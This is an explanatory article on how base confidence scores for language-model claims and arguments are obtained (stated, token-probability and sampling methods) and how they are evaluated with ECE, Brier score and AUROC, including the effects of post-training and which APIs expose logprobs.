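# Base confidence for language model claims: stated, token-based and sampled scores, and how they are tested

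## What a base confidence is and how its quality is measured

A base confidence is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to believe a claim or an argument before weighing the reasons for and against it. A value near 1 means the claim looks true, a value near 0 means it looks false, and 0.5 favors neither. When a large language model (a system trained to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) produces or judges the claim, the number usually comes from the model too. Different ways of getting this number from the model often give different results.

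*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" as an illustration, adapted from a test of common misconceptions. The simplest way to get a confidence score for this claim is to prompt the model for a probability. It might write "70%", which is its verbalised confidence. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word when asked whether the claim is true or false, whichever word it goes on to write. Sampling-based confidence is the share of replies that amount to yes when the model is asked "Were Kepler's works ever banned in Spain?" repeatedly, for example twenty times. Fourteen such replies would give 0.7. The verbalised and sampling-based scores match here because the example is made up, but a real model's scores can differ.

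### Three routes to a number

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able" (adapted from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the distribution over next tokens. Software builds a reply one token at a time by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again.

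The sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower settings shift weight towards the most likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples are essentially identical and their agreement carries no information.

The quality of a confidence score also depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training on very large amounts of data produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a "base model", which continues text. Developers then usually turn it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with, by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often with rewards for preferred or correct replies. This extra training can make the confidence score less reliable. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley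 and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. In base models that gave short or one-sentence answers, the share of samples in the largest group tracked how often that answer was right. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this match.

The same work illustrates why token probabilities are awkward to use for anything longer than a word. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These all give the same answer, but the model splits its probability among the three strings, so no single string's probability is its confidence in Paris.

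Sampling avoids the wording problem, but counting samples estimates how often a model generates an answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) distinguishes this frequency from the credence the model would give to the answer being correct. Sample counts estimate that credence only if the two coincide, which most work on sampling assumes. A verbalised score avoids that assumption but requires the model to report on itself accurately, which is at least as demanding.

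In practice, the routes give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models with two other signals, the agreement of sampled answers and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Pooled over models and tasks, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the other signals was 0.086, close to no relation. Probes are a separate route that requires access to the model's internals. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a hybrid that combines the model's own confidence with the consistency of its samples.

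### What the number is for

A system that may decline to answer needs a way of deciding when to do so. Ghosh and colleagues put one version of the choice to their models: one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one, nothing for a pass. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering earns

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points on average, which beats passing only when $p$ is above 2/3. Given a trustworthy $p$, the rule for abstaining follows from the stakes, and different stakes move the threshold.

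A system can also answer every time and use its confidence to flag doubtful answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops on its errors, so people know which answers to check, while the other model's errors look the same as its correct answers. A system can also pass low-confidence cases to a larger, more expensive model.

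An argumentative LLM uses base confidence as the starting point for a calculation. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. A fixed formula, usually DF-QuAD, then raises or lowers the claim's own score based on the arguments' scores. In the Kepler example of Freedman and colleagues, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the system returned "true", whereas direct questioning had returned "false".

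Researchers in formal argumentation call the starting number a base score, or an argument's intrinsic strength. "Base confidence" is a newer name for it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) uses the term in a web tool that draws the arguments as a tree and shows each one's base confidence beside its text. A user who thinks the model has overrated an argument can move a slider, and the tool recomputes the verdict. The app gets the number by asking the model directly, but the term also fits starting scores produced by the other methods.

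### An answer, a claim and an argument are different things to score

Most research on confidence in language models concerns the answers a model gives to questions, and the score is meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. For a claim that somebody else has written, the score is the probability that the claim is true. This difference matters when the score is low. A score of 0.2 on an answer means that the model's answer is probably wrong, while the same score on a claim supports a fairly firm verdict of "false", with confidence 0.8.

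A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Every model they tested was significantly more confident when the answer appeared as its own. Some methods, at least in their usual form, cannot score a claim the model did not generate. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) used three sampling-based methods to score the arguments their models wrote, but could not apply them to the claims under debate, because those claims came from a dataset and there was no set of generations to compare. The claims had to start either at a neutral 0.5 or at a number obtained by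 prompting.

Scoring an argument is harder to define, because an argument can be false, or true but irrelevant. The attacking argument in the Kepler example opens with the words "Without access to precise historical records". That may accurately describe the model's situation, but it is hardly evidence that Spain took no action against Kepler's books. An argument that a Spanish index of forbidden books lists Kepler by name would settle the question if it were true, but it could be false.

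Freedman and colleagues combine both considerations into one number. They ask the model how confident it is that the argument "presents a compelling case" for or against the claim, and tell it to consider both how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and whether the argument is accurate and truthful. The response scale introduces a third wording, running from "definitely invalid" to "definitely valid". *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses nearly the same request. A score of 0.5 could reflect doubt about either the argument's truth or its relevance. A method that is good at telling true statements from false ones might therefore be mediocre at scoring arguments, so results from question answering do not automatically carry over.

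### Calibration and discrimination

A set of scores is calibrated if each score matches how often the answers with that score are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so no single answer can show that a score of 0.8 was right or wrong. It is also separate from accuracy, since a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

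Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A model that always reports 0.7 has none. Scores can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every correct answer gets 0.3 and every wrong one gets 0.2.

Most of the literature uses three metrics. Each can be computed from just a score $p_i$ for every answer and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

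Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero is best. Ten bins of equal width are common, but the choice of bins can change the result. For the probe in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same questions and scores.

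The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. If an answer's true chance of being correct is $q$, a confidence of $p$ has an expected penalty of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Reporting honest probabilities is therefore the best strategy. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and expected calibration error (ECE) is not one.

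AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Writing $p^+$ for the score of the correct answer and $p^-$ for the score of the wrong one, and counting ties as one half, as Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, do,

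$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The value depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

### Ten answers, scored three ways

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have a score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

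The model is overconfident in both groups. The 0.9 group has an accuracy of 0.8, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The 0.6 group has an accuracy of 0.4, so its gap is 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$.

For the Brier score, the four correct answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the one wrong answer adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two correct answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, more than a third of which comes from the wrong answer at 0.9. Dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225.

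AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, so six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs (four correct answers at 0.9 against three wrong ones at 0.6). Ten pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 5. The wrong answer has the higher score in the remaining two. AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.708.

If every answer instead gets a score of 0.6, the overall accuracy, all ten answers land in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is exactly zero. But this score is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for all of them. The table also includes a third option, which keeps the model's two groups but replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, the accuracies observed in those groups.

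| Scores given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.708 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.708 |

The constant has a better ECE than the model's own scores but a slightly worse Brier score. A standard decomposition shows why, with the Brier score equal to reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap, which is 0.025 for the model's scores. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, here 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, and here it is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The model's Brier score is therefore $0.025 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225$. The constant has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24.

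The last row of the table matters in practice. With some labelled data, one can usually correct poor calibration by mapping each score to a new value. No mapping can make the constant score discriminate, because it holds no information about which answers are better. Discrimination is therefore the more valuable property if one has to choose between the two.

The constant's perfect ECE also depends on averaging all ten answers together. A constant 0.6 is 0.2 too low on the five answers that the model had scored 0.9 and 0.2 too high on the other five, and these errors cancel in the average. More generally, Matta and colleagues point out that calibration is a property of a score on a particular set of questions, so a score that is calibrated on a benchmark can be far off on any one topic within it.

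In practice, a score can achieve a low ECE by staying close to the base rate. Ghosh and colleagues had 842 questions on which all three of their signals were available, and the models got 28% of them right. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among samples, because it stayed close to that 28%. However, its resolution was half that of sample agreement, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve.

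The most important metric depends on how the scores are used. If they only decide which answers a person checks first, their order is all that matters, and AUROC is the right test. A fixed threshold, such as the 2/3 above, needs calibrated scores. An argumentative LLM does arithmetic on its base scores, so their size can matter as well as their order.

Arguments are also harder to test because all three metrics need a right-or-wrong label for each scored item, and there is no answer key for whether an argument makes a "compelling case". Freedman and colleagues considered comparing the model's ratings with human ones, but expected people to disagree widely about any single argument. They instead judged the scores by whether the system reached the correct verdict on the claim. Zhou and colleagues do the same, and compute the Brier score from the claim's final strength and its true-or-false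 label. This makes testing possible, but the final strength also depends on which arguments the model wrote and on the formula that combined them, so a wrong verdict does not necessarily mean that the base confidences were poor.

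## Reading confidence from token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, so getting them takes no extra work. Turning them into a base confidence is harder, because a token probability measures how likely a token is to come next, and a claim can be likely text without being true.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

For each token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model first produces a raw score, the logit $z_i$, which can be any number. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

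$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1, so only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "True" is 4 higher than the logit for "False", and every other token is negligible, "True" gets a probability of 0.98. At a temperature of 2.5, the gap shrinks to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, but "True" is still the more likely token.

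Most answers have several tokens, and the model computes the probability of each one given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The product of these is the sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole answer $y$ with its $n$ tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. Developer interfaces usually report these logarithms under the name "logprobs".

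Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so longer answers score lower. Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A third option is to use only the first token's probability, $p(y_1\mid x)$. For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the first-token probability is 0.9. Any of the three could be called "the model's token confidence". The table adds a few longer texts.

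| Token probabilities | First token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 100 tokens at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99, then one at 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

The third row roughly represents a written argument. Its likelihood is about 3 in 100,000 whether the argument is sound or not, because it is a hundred tokens long. The geometric mean corrects for length but can hide doubt about a single important token. In the last row, the model gave one token a probability of only 0.1, and that token might be the date or name on which the whole argument depends. The text still scores 0.97, higher than a text with mild doubt spread evenly over its tokens.

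Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared the two whole-answer scores on three question-answering datasets with five open models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Plain sequence likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.715, against 0.646 for the length-normalised version, and did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions were all with Gemma-7B.

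The way the study labelled answers may have helped the unnormalised likelihood, which weakens the apparent case against normalising. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. Against the reference "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong. Such labels favor short answers, as does an unnormalised likelihood. The result is also weak evidence about arguments, which are much longer than the answers to trivia questions.

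First-token probability makes sense only when the first token is the answer. In "The capital of France is Paris" it is the probability of "The". Researchers therefore mostly use it on multiple-choice questions, where they ask for a single letter. The model always leaves some probability on tokens that are not options, so Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide by the total for the four letters:

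$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{p(j\mid x)}{\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p(k\mid x)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.45 and the four letters together 0.80, the confidence in A is 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. This confidence is relative to the other three options. Even if all four options are wrong, their confidences add up to 1, so at least one is 0.25 or more.

### One meaning, many wordings

Sequence likelihood scores one exact string, so it has the wording problem from the Paris example. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in three wordings, each with probability 0.2, and incorrectly in only one, with probability 0.3. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, but the most likely string is a wrong answer. A person who looked only at string likelihoods would conclude that the model is unsure and favors the wrong answer.

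The quantity one actually wants is a sum over wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues write it with a function $B$ that assigns every string $z$ to a meaning $k$:

$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

Nobody can list all the strings in this sum, so they estimated it from 50 sampled replies per question. Semantic entropy, a sampling-based score, uses the same grouping by meaning. This grouping is doubtful for arguments. If two paragraphs reach the same conclusion but share only one of their two reasons, it is unclear whether they make the same argument.

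The other solution is to stop the model from choosing the wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) listed lettered options in the prompt, so the model had to choose between "(A)", "(B)" and "(C)". They would not expect calibrated probabilities without visible options, because an option such as "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president". With letters, each option is a single token, so paraphrases no longer compete with it.

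### P(True)

The same method works for a single claim. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probability of the "True" option, which they call P(True). The token confidence for the Kepler claim is a score of this type.

P(True) can score a claim that the model did not write. Sequence likelihood, the product of a sentence's token probabilities, does this badly because it depends on how familiar and predictable the sentence is. A misconception that is common online could easily have a higher likelihood than its correction. P(True) puts the claim in the prompt, so the model conditions on the wording without having to predict it. The score comes from a single token, so it also does not penalize longer claims.

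Kadavath and colleagues first tested P(True) on answers that people had written. They took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. This is a fairly easy test, because random wrong answers are often easy to reject, as when one of the paper's illustrations offers Barack Obama as the first US president.

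Results were worse when the models judged their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie near the boundary of what it can tell apart, or that the model may simply be overconfident about them. Answers sampled from smaller models were easier to classify for models of every size. Two changes to the prompt helped:

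- Adding solved examples (up to 20) mainly improved calibration, with less effect on how well the scores separated right from wrong answers.
- Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly improved the scores on short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer code and worked solutions to math problems.

An argumentative LLM mostly needs scores for paragraphs that the same model has just written, which is the harder case on both counts. The gains from prompting also show that P(True) depends on the text placed before the answer, not only on the model and the claim.

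When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. A model that can rank visible options may still be poor at detecting when none of them is right. Good multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence about confidence in a single claim or argument, for which a true-or-false test is more relevant.

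The question in the prompt determines whether P(True) reflects an argument's truth or its relevance. Asking about truth and relevance separately would give a probability for each, but someone then has to decide how to combine them.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Early evidence on token probabilities was encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. This held even on TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to attract common false answers. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

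A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included calibration plots for the model before and after post-training, both on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which includes instruction tuning.

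There is good reason to expect a base model to be calibrated, because its pre-training loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from tokens to meanings. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less likely would reduce the training loss. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume, with partial proofs, that pre-training makes such improvements when they are easy to learn.

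How easy these adjustments are depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to start adjusting at the first token. It can do that only if it can predict what it will answer before writing anything. To test this, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict the spread of each model's own answers from the question alone. Models that learned this well were also better calibrated. Among base models that answered directly, size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues saw a different pattern, possibly because small models struggle more with the lettered format than with answering in their own words.

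The theory covers only training with a proper loss, which excludes most training on rewards and preferences. A comparison of three models descended from Mistral-7B is consistent with this limit. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both fairly well calibrated. The fine-tuned version was significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

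Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of what goes wrong, which they call preference collapse. Say 70% of people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$. A model that matched human opinion would split its probability between the two at about 70 to 30. Preference training tends to push the preferred reply's share well beyond that:

$$\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_w\mid x)+p(y_l\mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)$$

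The habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model piles its probability onto one letter whether or not the letter is right.

This type of damage may mostly affect the scale of the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In the softmax example above, the same change lowered 0.98 to 0.83. With only two options, changing the temperature never alters which of two claims scores higher, so AUROC stays the same. If a single temperature repairs the calibration, the training distorted the probabilities without removing the information in them.

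Xiao and colleagues tested stronger corrections on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and an initial ECE of 14% to 20%. Using a temperature chosen on held-out questions lowered the ECE to between 6% and 11%. Further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers lowered it to between 2.4% and 6.5% and slightly raised accuracy.

Results varied more on a dataset outside the training mix. Changing the temperature cut ECE by 74% for one model but by only 12% for another, and it did at least as well as the extra training for two of the four models. A temperature tuned on labelled claims would probably give similarly uneven results when applied to arguments.

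It is unclear how often post-training damages calibration. Xiao and colleagues chose their four models because these were especially poorly calibrated, and they report that the official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well in their tests. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found the opposite effect. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size, for all three confidence measures used.

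Both findings can be right, because "post-training" covers many procedures and the Mistral comparison shows that the choice of procedure matters. The safest reading is that preference training often makes token probabilities overconfident, and that each model needs to be checked separately.

Labelled questions are not always available for such a check. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that instead corrects a post-trained model's confidence by using a pre-trained model as the reference. The two models need not be related. The ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the reference.

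### After a reasoning trace

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working, before the final answer. This changes what the answer's token probability means, because the model computes it given the trace, which has usually already reached a conclusion. If the trace ends with "so the claim is false", the model will give the answer token "False" a probability close to 1. That probability is accurate as a prediction of the next token, but it reflects how clearly the trace reached its conclusion, and that conclusion may be wrong.

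Suppose 60% of the traces a model might write end in "true" and 40% end in "false", and that after any trace the model gives the matching word a probability of 0.99. A single run then reports a confidence of 0.99 in whichever answer it reached. The probability of "true" before any reasoning is an average over the traces $r$:

$$p(\text{true}\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(\text{true}\mid x,r)=0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.01\approx0.60$$

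All the model's uncertainty lies in which trace it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues track this with the probability that the reply will end in a given answer, given its first $i$ tokens. This probability starts at the model's overall confidence and moves to 0 or 1 as the tokens written so far settle the answer. The probability of the answer token after a trace is this same quantity measured near the end of the reply.

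Averaging over many traces recovers the 0.60, but that requires repeated sampling, and even the average may be badly calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the next, so its share of the samples was much too low as a confidence. The same models were calibrated on math when they had to answer immediately. This fits the theory, since a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its answer in advance. These experiments measured agreement among samples, so they do not directly test the token probability at the end of a trace.

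One can also switch the reasoning off and read the answer token's probability directly, but the score then applies to the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may be different and worse. Another option is to ask for P(True) on the finished answer in a new prompt that leaves out the trace. If the trace stays in the prompt, the model judges the answer after reading its own argument for it, and the original problem largely returns.

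### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can read all of its logits. Access has narrowed for models that companies offer only through an API. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, and give this as a reason for interest in asking models to state their confidence.

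In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove all requests for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return logprobs with reasoning off.

Even permitted requests have not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. The API returned the probability of the token the model had written, but for some models, requests for two or more alternatives failed. This can be a problem for P(True), because if the model writes "False", the probability of "True" is among the alternatives.

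Google offered logprobs for Gemini models but stopped offering them for newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, which show the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that these newer models returned no logprobs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied in the thread that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it is consistent with *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, in which a user's request failed with the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model".

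Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. The Chinese-language documentation for this feature, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists logprobs among the request fields that the system ignores.

| Models | Token probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to developer forum posts |
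| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible route | No, the request has no effect |
| Open-weight models run by the user | Yes, for every token |

A system built on a closed model can still use token scores if it passes its claims and arguments to an open-weight model and takes P(True) from that model's token probabilities. The base confidence then comes from the open-weight model, which may be less accurate on the subject than the model that wrote the arguments.

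## Asking the model to state its confidence

The most direct way to get a base confidence is to ask the model for one. This works with any model that writes text, including closed models that return no token probabilities, and for any claim or argument, whoever wrote it. But the number depends heavily on how one asks.

### Ways of asking

A model can state its confidence with its answer or when asked in a second message. The prompt can request a number or a phrase such as "highly likely", and it can tell the model to reason first or reply at once.

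Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several ways of asking a model for its confidence. In the one-turn version, they asked for only the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. In the two-turn version, they asked for only the guess first, then for the probability in a second message. In another version, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the most probable guess as the answer. They also tried replacing the number with a list of phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

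More recent studies use a format with ten classes. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tell the model to reason through the question step by step, then assess its confidence by reviewing its thinking, and finally choose a class. The classes run from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The prompt lists these ranges, but the model replies with only the name of the class. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use a similar set of ten classes in a separate prompt that contains the question, the answer options and the model's earlier answer.

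These prompts are all about answers to questions. For claims, Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, use a prompt from the work on argumentative LLMs. They give the model a statement and ask for its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the statement is "correct, accurate, and truthful". They also tell the model that it can err on the side of caution and give moderate probabilities when unsure. This may reduce overconfidence, but could also pull scores towards 50% for claims the model could have judged well. The prompt did better on validation data than three alternatives written by an OpenAI model.

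### The early case for asking

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

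Most of these models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated answer probabilities by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. The finding is therefore about how stated confidence compares with sampling-based confidence. The table gives the ECE for ChatGPT.

| How the score was obtained | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
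| One guess and its probability, one turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses with probabilities, one turn | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

With a single guess, stated confidence halved the error only on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, ChatGPT had to give four guesses to halve the error, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking for four guesses may also help simply because listing more candidates leaves less probability for the first.

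When the model gave a single guess, asking for its confidence in a second turn made calibration worse. The reason is unclear, especially since Kumaran and colleagues found that newer open models already contain a confidence signal just after the answer. Reasoning step by step did not improve calibration either.

The gains were mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not by AUROC. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored 0.869 with sample agreement and 0.896 with four guesses, and on SciQ the two methods scored almost the same. Llama 2's ranking score on TriviaQA fell from 0.865 to 0.793 with a single guess, although its ECE halved. A better prompt can correct the scale of the scores while adding little information about which answers are right.

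### Scores crowd at the top

Later studies looked at which numbers models state. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer, on multiple-choice questions and grade-school math problems. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. Overall, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.15 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

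Small models are worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of trivia questions, although it answered only 57% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. A score based on the probabilities of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the model had useful information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

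If a model gives nearly every argument a base score of 0.95, a weak argument counts as much as a strong one, and the verdict depends mostly on how many arguments each side has.

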